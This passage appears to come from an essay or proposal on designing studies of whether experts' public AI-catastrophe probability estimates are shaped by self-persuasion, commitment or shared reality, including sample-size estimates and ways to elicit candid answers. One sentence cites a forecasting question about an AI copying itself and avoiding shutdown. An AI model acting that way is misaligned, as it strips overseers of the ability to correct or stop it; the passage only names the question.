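Shading and commitment predict the same results until the experts see the new evidence. Self-persuasion and shared reality differ mainly in what they predict after an expert addresses the sceptical audience. Her belief should change then only if making the case is enough by itself, as self-persuasion predicts. The researchers would need to record what each expert said, because one who wanted to shock the sceptics might tell them 48% and then persuade herself that the risk is higher than she had thought. They should also repeat the last step with reassuring evidence for half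 of the experts, since commitment should make experts slower to revise their beliefs in either direction.

The main practical problem is the number of experts needed. If one person's answers vary from day to day by 0.7 in log-odds, as Christiano's description of his own figures suggests, and the researchers take only one estimate at each stage, they would need about 73 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two audiences due to self-persuasion. They would need more than 2,000 per group to detect the shared-reality effect in the table, because the worried audience's view is so close to the expert's own. Averaging four independent estimates at each stage would cut these numbers by three-quarters. Using a trusted audience with a much more extreme view would also help.

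Many well-known experts have already given a p(doom) in public, so assigning them to an experiment's silent group would not undo that commitment. Researchers could instead recruit younger specialists, or ask about an outcome and deadline for which the experts have never given a number.

The researchers also cannot pay for accuracy, as the debating study did. They could pay for AI forecasts that can be checked within a few years and look for the same patterns, but such questions may have little connection with p(doom). One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether independent testers would discover by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

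Finally, a private answer may not be candid, because the researchers are an audience too. An expert who told a committee 17% might repeat that figure to the researchers to stay consistent, which would look like self-persuasion. A third party could hold the answers under code numbers to reduce this pressure. The researchers could also ask separately how likely advanced AI is by a given date and how likely catastrophe would be if it arrived, then multiply the two probabilities. If an expert says 17% but her answers imply 30%, she may be repeating 17% only because she said it publicly. People's probabilities are often inconsistent anyway, so the researchers would have to check whether such mismatches were more common among experts who had voiced a figure than among those who hadn't.
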